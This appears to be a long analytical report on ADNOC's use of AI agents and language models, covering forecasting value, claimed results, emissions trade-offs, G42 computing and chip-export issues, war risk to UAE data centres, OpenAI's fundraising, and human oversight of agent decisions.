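They would also need an accurate map of export routes. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models world crude trade with 163 active nodes and sends all of the UAE's exports through the strait. That simplification may be reasonable for studying which importers would run short, but it would be a serious error for ADNOC because it leaves out the pipeline to Fujairah, the company's most valuable export route if the strait closed.

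### What nobody could have forecast

Better coordination would not have helped ADNOC predict when the war would start or how long it would last. Even the next month was hard to predict. Gulf crude exports rose by 4.4 million barrels a day between August and September, to 13.9 million, so anyone who had booked September's ships based on August's exports would have had room for only about two-thirds of the oil.

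Some decisions don't need an accurate forecast. Suppose ADNOC can reserve tanker space for $4 a barrel, which it pays whether or not the ships can sail. If they do sail, exporting the oil now earns $20 a barrel more than leaving it underground. Reserving the space makes sense if the chance of sailing is above 20%, so an agent's estimate of 50% would lead to the same decision as an estimate of 70%.

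At a 60% chance of sailing, reserving space every time earns an average of $8 a barrel. A perfect forecast would raise this to $9.60, because ADNOC would no longer pay for ships that couldn't sail. The most ADNOC should pay for any forecast is therefore $1.60 a barrel.

Long-term investments are much more sensitive. A hypothetical $3 billion pipeline that carries 500,000 barrels a day around the strait and saves $20 on each barrel during a closure would pay for itself after 300 days of closure. It might never do so if the strait stayed open for the next 30 years. Today's shadow price measures how much the pipeline would help now, but the decision to build it depends on how often the strait will close, and agents have no special knowledge of that. This uncertainty matters because ADNOC plans to award $55 billion of projects from 2026 to 2028 (Gharaibeh, 2026, *Adnoc to Speed Growth With $55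 Billion Project Awards Post-OPEC*).

ADNOC could find out how much of any gain comes from coordination and how much from forecasting. For six months, its planners and the agents would each draw up plans from the same data and the same official price forecast, but only the planners' plans would take effect. Any difference in the value of the plans would come from coordination. The agents would then plan again with their own price forecasts to show whether those forecasts added value. The test should use future months rather than the spring of 2026, because the training data of a model trained since then may include the closure of the strait.

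## What ADNOC's earlier AI projects achieved

ADNOC had already been using language models, including some of OpenAI's, for three years when it signed the Frontier agreement. It has put AI into wide use quickly, but how much oil, money or time this has saved is much less clear. Nearly all the figures come from ADNOC or its suppliers, usually without the baseline an outsider would need to check them.

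### Copilot in the office

In November 2023 ADNOC introduced Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that uses OpenAI's technology and works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. ADNOC describes itself as the first energy company to roll out generative AI (AI that produces text or images) across the whole business. By late 2024 many of the largest oil companies had done the same, often with Copilot, according to JPT's *In Abu Dhabi the oil and gas industry gets a glimpse*.

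ADNOC reported in November 2025 that more than 40,000 employees had completed AI training, that utilisation was above 90% and that it was gaining over 70,000 hours of work a month. Masdar (2025), an Abu Dhabi clean energy company that Al Jaber also chairs, published the figures. If the hours come from those 40,000 people, each saves about 1.75 hours a month on average, or five minutes per working day. That saving is small enough to be believable, and the total equals the working time of roughly 440 full-time employees.

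The announcement does not explain how ADNOC counted the hours. Companies often multiply the number of documents an assistant has summarised by an assumed time saving. If ADNOC assumed each summary saved ten minutes, but employees spent five minutes checking it, the real saving would be half the reported one. Future savings will be harder to credit to either product now that ADNOC's staff also have ChatGPT Enterprise.

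### ENERGYai and its 90-day trial

In November 2024, ADNOC and AIQ announced ENERGYai, a system of AI agents for specialist work such as interpreting seismic surveys. AIQ developed it with G42 and Microsoft, and it included OpenAI's models. The companies expected it to speed up the building of detailed geological models for underground carbon dioxide storage by up to 75%, according to World Oil's *ADNOC and AIQ launch agentic AI solution for global energy transformation* (2024). That forecast does not necessarily apply to oil fields. They also expected ENERGYai to cut the time needed for development plans from one to two years to weeks.

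In January 2025 they reported on a 90-day trial. According to Gulf Today, the system used a 70-billion-parameter language model. The model was probably not one of OpenAI's, since OpenAI had not published the sizes of its recent commercial models. If it was not, the trial is better evidence about ADNOC's data and AIQ's engineering than about the models ADNOC will use on Frontier.

The main result was a 70% improvement in accuracy in "major seismic interpretation aspects". Geologists interpret a seismic survey by tracing rock layers and faults through a blurry image. If the old method found 50 of every 100 faults, a 70% improvement would raise this to 85. But if it already found 80, the same calculation would give an impossible 136, so the companies would have to mean that errors fell by 70%, from 20 missed faults to 6. ADNOC and AIQ did not give the starting accuracy, so readers cannot tell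 which calculation they used.

What they counted as the right answer also matters, because nobody can look at a fault three kilometres underground. They could have compared the agents' interpretation with one by experienced geologists, but that would show only whether the two agree, not whether either is right. A stronger test would be to hide the records of several wells from the agents, ask them how deep each rock layer lies there, and compare their answers with what the drillers found.

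In the trial, ENERGYai also detected errors in operational data, standardised formats and filled out incomplete datasets. This could matter more to Frontier than the trial's more eye-catching results. Old records probably slow field planning, so a system that reliably corrects well names and units would save engineers a lot of tedious work. The trial does not show how well this works with an ordinary team, because AIQ credited the result partly to more than 100 specialists, and a small field office will not have that many people to help its agents.

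### From the contract to the rollout

AIQ announced its $340 million contract with ADNOC in March 2025. It plans to install ENERGYai and related tools over three years at all of ADNOC's upstream assets, which include more than 28 producing fields, according to JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI*. Spread evenly over 28 fields, the cost would be about $12 million per field. The first full version, due in mid-2025, was to have five agents for work on underground rock.

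ADNOC began rolling out ENERGYai that year, according to its annual review, *2025*. The passage on ENERGYai describes it as saving time and improving precision but gives no figures, including for the number of fields that use it. The lack of figures doesn't indicate a delay, because the contract runs until about March 2028. ADNOC therefore signed the Frontier agreement with more than a year of the ENERGYai rollout left.

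By then ADNOC had also brought in other suppliers. In November 2025 it agreed with Microsoft to develop agents together to "drive autonomous operations". ADNOC also works with SLB, the oilfield services company formerly called Schlumberger. Their joint system AiPSO helps engineers get more from existing wells and equipment. The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026) reports that the two companies announced another system in August 2026, for monitoring and managing drilling on 120 rigs. Those rigs make up most of ADNOC Drilling's fleet.

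ADNOC uses so many systems that it could easily count the same benefit more than once. If a crew finishes a well three days early, SLB might credit its drilling software, AIQ its better picture of the rock, and the crew its experience drilling four similar wells nearby. If ADNOC adds up these estimates, three saved days could become six or nine.

### The reported results

At ADIPEC in November 2025, Al Jaber said that ADNOC had more than 200 uses of AI and that they were helping to cut unplanned shutdowns by half, Bloomberg reported. *ADNOC's AiPSO Rollout With SLB*, published on the website AI in Arabia, credits $500 million of value to CPAD, ADNOC's system for predicting equipment failures. The website is a weaker source than Bloomberg, so the figure needs confirmation from ADNOC before anyone relies on it.

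| Reported result | Who reported it | Starting point | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 hours of work gained a month | ADNOC and Microsoft | Not given | Since November 2023 |
| 70% better accuracy in parts of seismic interpretation | ADNOC and AIQ | Not given | 90-day trial |
| More than 200 uses of AI | Al Jaber | Not needed for a count | By November 2025 |
| Unplanned shutdowns cut by half | Al Jaber | Unclear | Unclear |
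| $500 million of value from CPAD | AI in Arabia | Unclear | Unclear |

The count of 200 uses is evidence of effort but not of benefit, because a use could be anything from tuning the compressors at a large gas plant to sorting invoices.

### What could halve unplanned shutdowns

AI can detect early signs of a breakdown, so that crews can replace a worn part before it fails. The claim that shutdowns fell by half is therefore plausible. It is also the most important claim in the table, because each shutdown can halt the production of thousands of barrels. But Al Jaber credited AI only with "helping", so other causes may have contributed.

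A fall in unplanned shutdowns can also overstate the gain in production. Suppose a plant loses 100 days a year to 20 breakdowns of five days each. AI then gives early warning of ten of them, and crews fix each of those faults during a planned two-day stop. Unplanned shutdowns fall by half, but lost days fall by only 30%, to 70. ADNOC should therefore publish the oil and gas lost to all stops, planned and unplanned.

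Better maintenance, new equipment, a mild summer or an unusually bad starting year could produce the same fall in breakdowns. For example, if breakdowns had jumped from 20 to 40 in one year because of a faulty batch of valves, the number would probably have returned to about 20 anyway.

The effect of AI will be even harder to isolate from now on. On the day Al Jaber spoke, ADNOC announced agreements with Gecko Robotics, an American company whose robots inspect industrial equipment. They included a multiyear deal to use its software at ADNOC Gas, according to Inspectioneering's *ADNOC and Gecko Robotics sign three deals* (2025). If a robot finds a corroded pipe before it bursts, that is partly due to the robot's sensors as well as any AI that analyses the readings. The war also distorts the figures for 2026, because a plant that stands idle while tankers cannot leave the Gulf has fewer chances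 to break down. A fair comparison would use breakdowns per thousand hours of operation.

ADNOC could measure the effect of AI fairly cheaply. It could run the software on a group of machines for a year and record the warnings without showing them to the crews. If 40 machines failed and the software had warned of 26 of those failures in time, acting on the warnings could have prevented at most 65% of the failures. The record would also show the false alarms, which matter because crews soon ignore a system that sends them to inspect healthy pumps. ADNOC would have to exclude any machine whose failure could injure somebody.

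### Where outside evidence could come from

Audited accounts are of limited use in checking the $500 million figure. Even if it were correct and all of it came in one year, a company selling 4 million barrels a day would earn the same amount from a rise of 34 cents a barrel in the oil price, so nobody could pick out the gain from the company's total profit.

Presight, which calls itself AIQ's major shareholder, according to NS Energy, is a listed company, so its published accounts could at least show whether the rollout is on schedule. The ENERGYai contract averages about $113 million a year, and much lower revenue from it would suggest that the work was behind schedule. Higher revenue would show only that ADNOC had paid AIQ. ADNOC also owns part of AIQ and gains if its value rises, which gives ADNOC another reason to describe ENERGYai as a success.

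Engineering papers could provide better evidence if they compared wells or machines with and without the software. ADNOC's own engineers would probably write many of them, but other engineers could at least examine the method. ADNOC's foreign partners may be best placed to check whether a new system lowers costs, because they help pay for the fields and have their own experts.

The wider industry is optimistic that AI investments will pay off but has not settled the question either. Waters reports in *Powering Possible 2026 report highlights contribution of AI to energy resilience* that 63% of energy leaders surveyed in 2026 by ADNOC, its investment arm XRG and Microsoft expected their existing AI investments at least to cover their costs, and 89% expected the same of future investments. These are expectations rather than measured returns. More than a third of the leaders did not expect their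 existing projects to break even, which is notable because the survey's sponsors want the industry to use more AI.

### What Frontier adds to ENERGYai

ADNOC presents Frontier as a supplement to ENERGYai, but the two overlap in development planning. ADNOC and its partners have promised faster work three times in two years:

| Date | System | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | ENERGYai | Development plans in weeks instead of one to two years |
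| March 2025 | ENERGYai | "Essential business processes" in days instead of months |
| November 2026 | OpenAI Frontier | Complete development plans in hours instead of months |

Stanciuc reported on the day of the Frontier signing that planning still took months, which suggests that ENERGYai had not yet cut complete plans to weeks. ENERGYai may have reached only a few fields so far, or it may speed up only one part of a plan. The promises may also concern different kinds of plan, since a master plan for a field with several stacked reservoirs takes much more work than a plan for a few new wells.

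ENERGYai may already have helped. If the same kind of plan took one to two years in 2024 and takes less than a year in 2026, that is an improvement, though far short of the original promise. ADNOC could settle this by publishing how long its plans took in 2023 and in 2026, from the first request for data to final approval.

The most sensible division of work would be for ENERGYai to handle subsurface analysis and Frontier to connect its results with the rest of the business. For example, an ENERGYai agent might find that a fault splits a reservoir in two. A Frontier agent could then work out that the field needs another injection well, that the nearest water pipeline is full, and that the extra cost makes a different field the better investment. ENERGYai was also meant to reach the downstream business, but its contract with AIQ covers upstream work, so Frontier would add the most clearly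 by linking to refining, shipping and sales.

This division may be hard to maintain. In *From AI ambition to industrial-scale deployment at ADIPEC 2026*, Waters reports that AIQ's chief executive, Dennis Jol, told the 2026 event that the UAE's AI industry was a cake with five layers, including data, computing and AI models. "We sit on top of that," he said. Frontier also sits on top of the models, so AIQ and OpenAI could end up selling ADNOC the same thing. Engineers would have a more immediate problem if an ENERGYai agent and a Frontier agent recommended different sites for a well. Someone would have to find out whether the agents had used different data, oil prices or geological models.

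A blind comparison of the two systems' plans for the same field would show whether ADNOC needs both. If Frontier's plan were no better, ADNOC could limit Frontier to the commercial work and avoid paying twice for planning.

### Emissions per barrel and in total

Lower emissions are one of the aims of the agents ADNOC and Microsoft are developing together. The companies did not say how large the reduction would be when they announced the agreement, but there are good reasons to expect emissions to fall. AI can detect gas leaks sooner or run compressors on less fuel. Fewer breakdowns also reduce emissions, because operators burn off less gas.

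ADNOC's best argument is that these savings are real regardless of demand for oil. As long as people drive and fly, somebody will supply the fuel, and it is better if that supplier wastes less energy. Extra oil from ADNOC could lower global emissions if it replaced oil that takes much more energy to produce. AI may also help to store carbon dioxide, and ADNOC and AIQ promised faster geological models for this purpose in 2024.

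Environmental groups such as Greenpeace object to selling AI to oil companies because it can help them produce more oil. This could happen even if nobody tells an agent to raise output. Suppose an oil company expects to sell its oil for $60 a barrel and a new project would cost $62 a barrel, so it leaves the oil in the ground. If AI cuts the cost to $58, the project becomes profitable, and the field may then produce for 25 years. Emissions per barrel could fall throughout that time while total emissions rose.

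ADNOC is using AI while it expands. It will use AI in the phased development plan for Upper Zakum, a giant offshore field, according to Digital Refining's *ADNOC deepens energy partnerships with US energy companies*. The UAE's exit from OPEC also strengthened the critics' case. While a quota capped output, more efficient fields could save ADNOC money and fuel without adding much oil to the market. Now ADNOC can sell the extra oil, as long as tankers and pipelines can carry it.

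A simple calculation shows how much extra oil would cancel the emissions savings. Suppose a company produces 4 million barrels a day and emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, which AI cuts by 10%, to 9 kilograms. Burning the products made from each barrel releases about 430 kilograms. The table shows how emissions change as output rises, assuming the world would not otherwise have burned the extra oil.

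| Extra output, barrels a day | Change in production emissions, tonnes a day | Change including burning, tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| 9,100 | −3,900 | About 0 |
| 150,000 | −2,650 | +61,850 |
| 444,400 | 0 | +191,100 |

The company could raise output by 11% before its own production emissions returned to their old level. If emissions from burning the fuel are also counted, a 0.23% increase in output would cancel the saving. The 150,000 barrels in the third row equal the gap between ADNOC's 2025 capacity and its 2027 target. AI would account for only part of that growth, and ADNOC may not use all of the new capacity.

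The table overstates how much ADNOC's extra oil adds to global emissions, because extra oil lowers the price a little and leads some other producers to pump less. Suppose 100 extra barrels from ADNOC cause others to cut 70, and each of those 70 would have emitted 30 kilograms in production and 430 when burned. Each extra ADNOC barrel then adds 439 − 0.7 × 460 = 117 kilograms to global emissions instead of 439. In that case, ADNOC could produce about 34,000 extra barrels a day, still less than 1% of its output, before the added emissions cancelled the saving. The extra oil would add no emissions only if at least 95 of every 100 barrels replaced another producer's.

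The critics therefore have the stronger case if AI raises ADNOC's output by even a few per cent, unless it also cuts production emissions by far more than 10%. OpenAI advertises an increase of up to 5% at an unnamed energy producer. If ADNOC raised its output of 4 million barrels a day by 5%, global emissions would rise by about 19,000 tonnes a day on the assumptions above, even after accounting for lower production emissions and cuts by other producers. If AI only made the same amount of oil cheaper and cleaner to produce, ADNOC would be right that emissions fall. To show which is happening, ADNOC would have to publish its total emissions and an estimate of the barrels that AI added, as well as emissions per barrel.

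## G42's part: computing, chips and investment

ADNOC's agents will call OpenAI's models on computers that G42 supplies in the UAE, though Stanciuc doesn't name a data centre. ADNOC will therefore depend on OpenAI for the models, on G42 for the computers and on the US government for permission to import the chips inside them.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. He is a brother of the president, who chairs ADNOC's board. Because of this family tie, ADNOC's managers may find it harder than an ordinary customer would to threaten to switch suppliers if G42's service is poor.

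### What running the models in the UAE protects

Suppose an engineer asks why a well has started to produce water. The agent collects 200 pages of the well's history and sends them, with the question, to a server that holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The server turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long calculation, and produces the answer a few letters at a time. The 200 pages stay in its memory while it works, and afterwards it can delete them or keep a copy in a log.

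With this server in the UAE, the pages don't have to leave the country, and the answers can still arrive if an undersea cable to Europe is damaged.

Foreign governments may still be able to obtain the data despite its location. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. A US court could therefore order OpenAI to hand over any ADNOC logs it can read, but OpenAI couldn't provide readable logs if they were encrypted and only ADNOC held the keys.

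| Matter | Effect of running the model in the UAE | What ADNOC would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Can stay in the country | Limits on remote access by OpenAI's and G42's staff |
| Storage | Can stay in the country | Contract terms on logs and backups |
| Control of the model | Little | A right to continue using it if there is a dispute |
| Updates | Little | Notice of each change and time to test it |
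| Supply of chips | None | Spare machines, and US licences for new ones |

OpenAI normally sells access to its best models without giving customers the weights, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying. It has probably kept control of the weights in the UAE too. If the US government ordered OpenAI to stop serving ADNOC, G42's computers would still work, but ADNOC's agents would have no model to call.

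ADNOC could prepare for this by keeping an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI published two such models in August 2025. They would be worse than GPT-6 Astra at planning a field, but they could still search old drilling reports during a legal dispute over the main service.

Model updates could also reach ADNOC months later than customers in the United States, because a new model may need more memory than the chips in the UAE have. ADNOC may not mind much, since a field planner gains more from a model that behaves the same way all year than from a slightly better one every few weeks.

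### OpenAI's local service and Inception42

OpenAI already runs models in the UAE through what Stanciuc calls its local inference service, which uses GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, in data centres there. Abu Dhabi's government uses the service for the food import pilot, so ADNOC is not relying on an untried idea. But the pilot needs much less computing. Checking one shipment might take a few documents and a few requests to the model, while an agent planning a field could make thousands of requests over several days. The companies have not said whether ADNOC will use the same service.

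G42's subsidiary Inception42 will help sell and install OpenAI's technology under its five-year agreement, which runs until about November 2031. The two companies will also build AI products together. ADNOC could benefit if, for example, Inception42 writes software that reads Arabic permit documents and spreads the cost over ten customers.

The arrangement also lets G42 earn money from the same project in two ways, by selling computing and through its consulting subsidiary. If an agent needs $500 of computing to study each layout for a field, testing 200 layouts costs $100,000 and testing 50 costs $25,000. If the last 150 rarely change the result, ADNOC should stop at 50, but a consultant whose parent company sells the computing has a reason to recommend all 200. ADNOC could remove most of this problem by paying a fixed monthly fee for computing or by having its own engineers set the limit.

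If agents become slow, the cause might be the model, an overloaded data centre or badly written software. G42 could be responsible for the data centre and its subsidiary for the software, so ADNOC would want its own measurements of how long each step takes.

### Stargate UAE and the 5-gigawatt campus

G42's best-known computing project is a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is much larger than anything ADNOC is likely to need. The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Data centre companies measure capacity by the electricity a site can use. The campus could use as much power as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

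The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 leads the project, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced in December 2026 that it had finished the first two buildings, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | State in early December 2026 |
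|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, commissioning beginning |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | Not finished; crews preparing for the next phase |
| Later phases | 4,000 megawatts | Planned, probably at several sites |

Engineers test the power, cooling and networks during commissioning, before customers depend on them, so Khazna's announcement doesn't mean that 200 megawatts are running. The Straits Times reported in September that this capacity was due online by the end of 2026, about three weeks after the announcement. Khazna has a separate 100-megawatt data centre project in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, according to The National's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

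There is no public evidence that ADNOC's agents will run at Stargate UAE. Stanciuc mentions the project straight after ADNOC's computing, but says only that G42 is building both. OpenAI's local service was already working for the food import pilot at the start of November, when the first Stargate buildings had not yet entered commissioning, so it was almost certainly using another data centre. ADNOC could start there too.

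By a rough calculation, ADNOC would need only a small part of the campus. Suppose 1,000 of its agents work at the same time, one chip can serve four of them, and each chip uses 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. They would need 250 chips and half a megawatt, or 0.25% of the first two buildings' power capacity. These numbers are invented, but even if ADNOC needed ten times as much power, it would use only 2.5%. A delay at Stargate UAE should not hold up ADNOC unless G42 has promised its existing capacity to other customers.

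### American chips and G42's Chinese ties

The most capable AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government requires a licence to export them to the UAE. Officials worry that China could use chips that American rules prevent it from buying. Somebody could ship the chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. Renting is harder to detect because the chips stay in the UAE, so an inspection would find none missing.

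G42 attracted particular concern because it had worked with Chinese companies. It ran Covid testing with the genetics company BGI, used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. G42 denied having links to the Chinese military.

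By then G42 had begun to side with the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. In early 2024 G42 said it had sold its investments in Chinese companies. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies gave the American and UAE governments binding assurances about security.

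The UAE made broader promises in 2025. The Straits Times reports that, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. American companies can also get licences for their own data centres in the UAE, as Microsoft has done.

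At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of what the first two Stargate buildings can supply. That is far more chips than ADNOC needs but far too few for the whole campus. G42 will need many more US approvals, or partners that bring their own chips, and the US government could change the terms with each new approval.

G42 has sold shares and removed equipment, and the American government evidently found these changes convincing enough to approve a large purchase. But they don't show who uses the computers from day to day. Regular outside checks of customer lists and usage records would be better evidence of that. The licence's reporting requirements may provide such checks, although the public won't see the results.

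ADNOC also has a Chinese partner, China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), which bought 8% of its main onshore concession in 2017 and whose researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on reservoir planning. If ADNOC's agents drew up a plan for a field in that concession, sending CNPC the finished plan would be ordinary business, but giving its engineers a login to request new cases from the agents would let a Chinese state company use restricted American chips. The published terms don't specify which kinds of sharing are allowed, so ADNOC should ask before it offers any partner direct access.

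### Data centres in a war zone

In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

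The UAE began to rethink the campus soon after the attacks started. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might store the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned but it was continuously reviewing the details.

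Spreading the computers across sites protects better against a single missile than against a long campaign. Suppose ADNOC's agents can run at either of two sites, and each site has a 5% chance of a serious outage each year. If the causes were unrelated, such as a fire at one site and a flood at the other, both would fail in about one year in 400. But if four of those five percentage points came from a war that would hit both sites, both would fail in about one year in 25. The attacks in March damaged two of Amazon's UAE sites, so a second site in the same country is a weaker backup than one with unrelated risks.

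The usual solution is a backup in another country, but that conflicts with the reason for running the models in the UAE. ADNOC could decide now which work may move abroad in an emergency. Tanker positions are fairly easy to buy from tracking companies, so an agent that matches ships to cargoes might run in Europe for a month without revealing much. Seismic surveys and trading plans should probably stay in the UAE, even if the agents that need them have to stop.

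The timing of an outage matters as much as its length. Field planning can usually wait a few weeks, but the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 also endangered the data centres, so ADNOC could lose its agents when it needed them most.

ADNOC would therefore need a way to reroute its oil and choose which wells to slow without OpenAI's models. It could keep an ordinary linear program on its own computers to compare the options, along with a recent list of pipeline capacities, tank levels and wells that can safely be slowed. Engineers could practise with it twice a year. Replacing destroyed AI servers would take much longer, because G42 would have to find the chips and might need a new American licence before Nvidia could ship them.

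### MGX and OpenAI's search for capital

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, has also invested in OpenAI. It first invested in October of that year and has not published the size of its stake. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX.

OpenAI was raising money again when ADNOC signed. It wanted about $30 billion and was talking to MGX and BlackRock, the American asset manager, at a valuation OpenAI had set itself, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). Several UAE funds might together provide as much as $10 billion, according to unnamed people cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) reports that some investors objected to the valuation and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion. The first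 results were reported after the signing in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the amount raised at $11 billion, citing a source, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put it at $15 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI raises $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion | The Next Web |
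| Early October | It seeks at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | 金融界 |
| 22 October | It cuts the price to $1.25 trillion and asks for signatures by the end of the next week | The Next Web |
| 2 November | ADNOC signs the Frontier agreement | Stanciuc |
| 6 November | News of the first $11 billion, with MGX and SoftBank taking part | Reuters |
| 12 November | The total reaches $15 billion | 24/7 Wall St. |

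By mid-November, OpenAI had raised half of what it wanted, at a valuation 11% below the one it first offered. The last figure is the least reliable, because 24/7 Wall St. took it from a post on X that cited CNBC. Reuters also puts the original valuation at $1.5 trillion, not $1.4 trillion. None of these reports gives MGX's contribution, so the $10 billion from October remains a figure from the negotiations.

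OpenAI was seeking money from the UAE. It was also negotiating for more computing capacity there, one person told CNBC, according to The Next Web. In February OpenAI had told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The UAE is an unusually useful partner for that plan because it has investment funds, cheap energy and a 5-gigawatt campus.

### A good product, or help for an investment?

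ADNOC may have chosen Frontier because it was the best product available. ADNOC already used OpenAI's models through Copilot and ENERGYai. It also wants models that run in the UAE, which OpenAI can provide and some competitors may not offer on the same terms. ADNOC buys AI from Microsoft and SLB too, so it doesn't reserve its contracts for companies in which Abu Dhabi invests.

Abu Dhabi may instead have used a state company to support its investment in OpenAI. A contract with a famous oil company makes OpenAI look more successful with large businesses, which helps it sell shares. OpenAI's deadline for investors fell around 30 October, and ADNOC signed on 2 November. Some of ADNOC's money may also return to Abu Dhabi when OpenAI pays G42 for computing.

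Paying OpenAI to raise the value of Abu Dhabi's stake in it would be a poor way to make money. Suppose ADNOC pays OpenAI $100 million a year for three years, and investors value OpenAI at 25 times its annual revenue. The contract would add $2.5 billion to OpenAI's value. If UAE funds invested $10 billion in a $30 billion round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion before the new money, they would buy about 0.78% of it. Abu Dhabi would have spent $300 million to gain about $20 million on paper. Even if G42 got back $40 million a year for computing, with no costs of its own, the combined return would fall far short of ADNOC's spending. The funds would need to own 12% of OpenAI to recover the full $300 million through the higher valuation.

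The timing is weak evidence as well. OpenAI held two large funding rounds in 2026, so many of its contracts that year fell close to a round. Altman's visit and ADIPEC also provided a convenient date for a ceremony.

A more believable version of the second reading involves national strategy. The UAE wants to become a centre for AI as its economy moves away from oil. It needs American chips, OpenAI needs capital and computing, and a contract with ADNOC strengthens the relationship between the UAE and OpenAI. ADNOC might then choose OpenAI over a slightly better competitor without anybody calculating the effect on MGX's shares in OpenAI. This could still be good for Abu Dhabi, but ADNOC's foreign partners and the outside shareholders in its listed companies might pay part of the cost without sharing the wider benefit.

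Records of how ADNOC chose OpenAI would be the best evidence of its reasons. If ADNOC gave agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same historical field data and OpenAI's produced the best plan, it would be hard to dispute that ADNOC chose OpenAI for its product. Trials by ADNOC's engineers in the spring would also point to an interest in the software. A first serious meeting in October would make the deal look more like part of the fundraising, as would a price well above what other companies of ADNOC's size pay.

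If OpenAI lists its shares, its filings may reveal a little. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, according to The Next Web, but Altman later said it was the wrong time to list. US rules require listed companies to disclose significant dealings with anyone who owns more than 5% of their shares. MGX may own less than that, and even if it owns more, a contract with ADNOC might not count as a dealing with MGX.

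ADNOC's later behaviour should be easier to observe. If ENERGYai or a competitor did better than Frontier in a blind test of field planning, a customer that wanted a good product would stop using Frontier for that work, and perhaps keep it for shipping. If ADNOC instead renewed the whole contract at the same price without an explanation, the investment would be a more likely reason than the product's quality.

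## Human oversight, errors and cyber security

ADNOC's main publicly stated safeguard against a bad plan is its promise that experts will oversee "consequential decisions". How well this works depends on how often agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes an engineer would notice, and what an agent can do before anyone checks.

### Which decisions are consequential?

The simplest way to decide which of an agent's decisions need human approval is by the amount of money involved. ADNOC could require approval for anything that commits it to spending more than, say, $10 million. But this rule would miss choices that an agent makes early in an analysis, before any money is committed. Suppose an agent starts with 200 layouts for a field and drops 150 after a quick estimate, including the one that would have been best. The engineer who approves the final layout would see a reasonable plan,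 but wouldn't know that a better one had been dropped.

It also matters whether ADNOC can undo the decision. The table gives some hypothetical examples.

| An agent's choice | What a mistake could cost | Can ADNOC undo it? | Reasonable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which old reports to search | A few hours of work | Yes | Occasional checks |
| Which layouts to drop | A better plan that nobody sees | Yes, if the agent records them | An engineer re-examines a random sample |
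| Where to move a well | Much of the cost of the well | Not after drilling | An engineer approves the move first |
| How big to make a gas plant | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hardly | A second team repeats the calculation |
| The pressure at which a well closes automatically | Lives | Not after an accident | Agents have no access |

An expert also needs enough information to disagree. She can use a two-page summary to check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers, but she needs the source records, the simulator settings and the rejected options to check whether the numbers are right.

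If a thorough check takes three hours per layout, checking 200 layouts would take one engineer 15 weeks, and ADNOC would lose most of the speed it is paying for. The engineer could instead check the best five thoroughly and a random ten of the others more quickly, which would take about a week.

Someone must also be accountable for mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An engineer who has 20 minutes to approve a plan that took agents two days to prepare would be in that position. ADNOC could avoid this by naming an approver for each type of decision, giving that person the right to delay it, and recording what information they saw when they approved it.

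### How small errors add up

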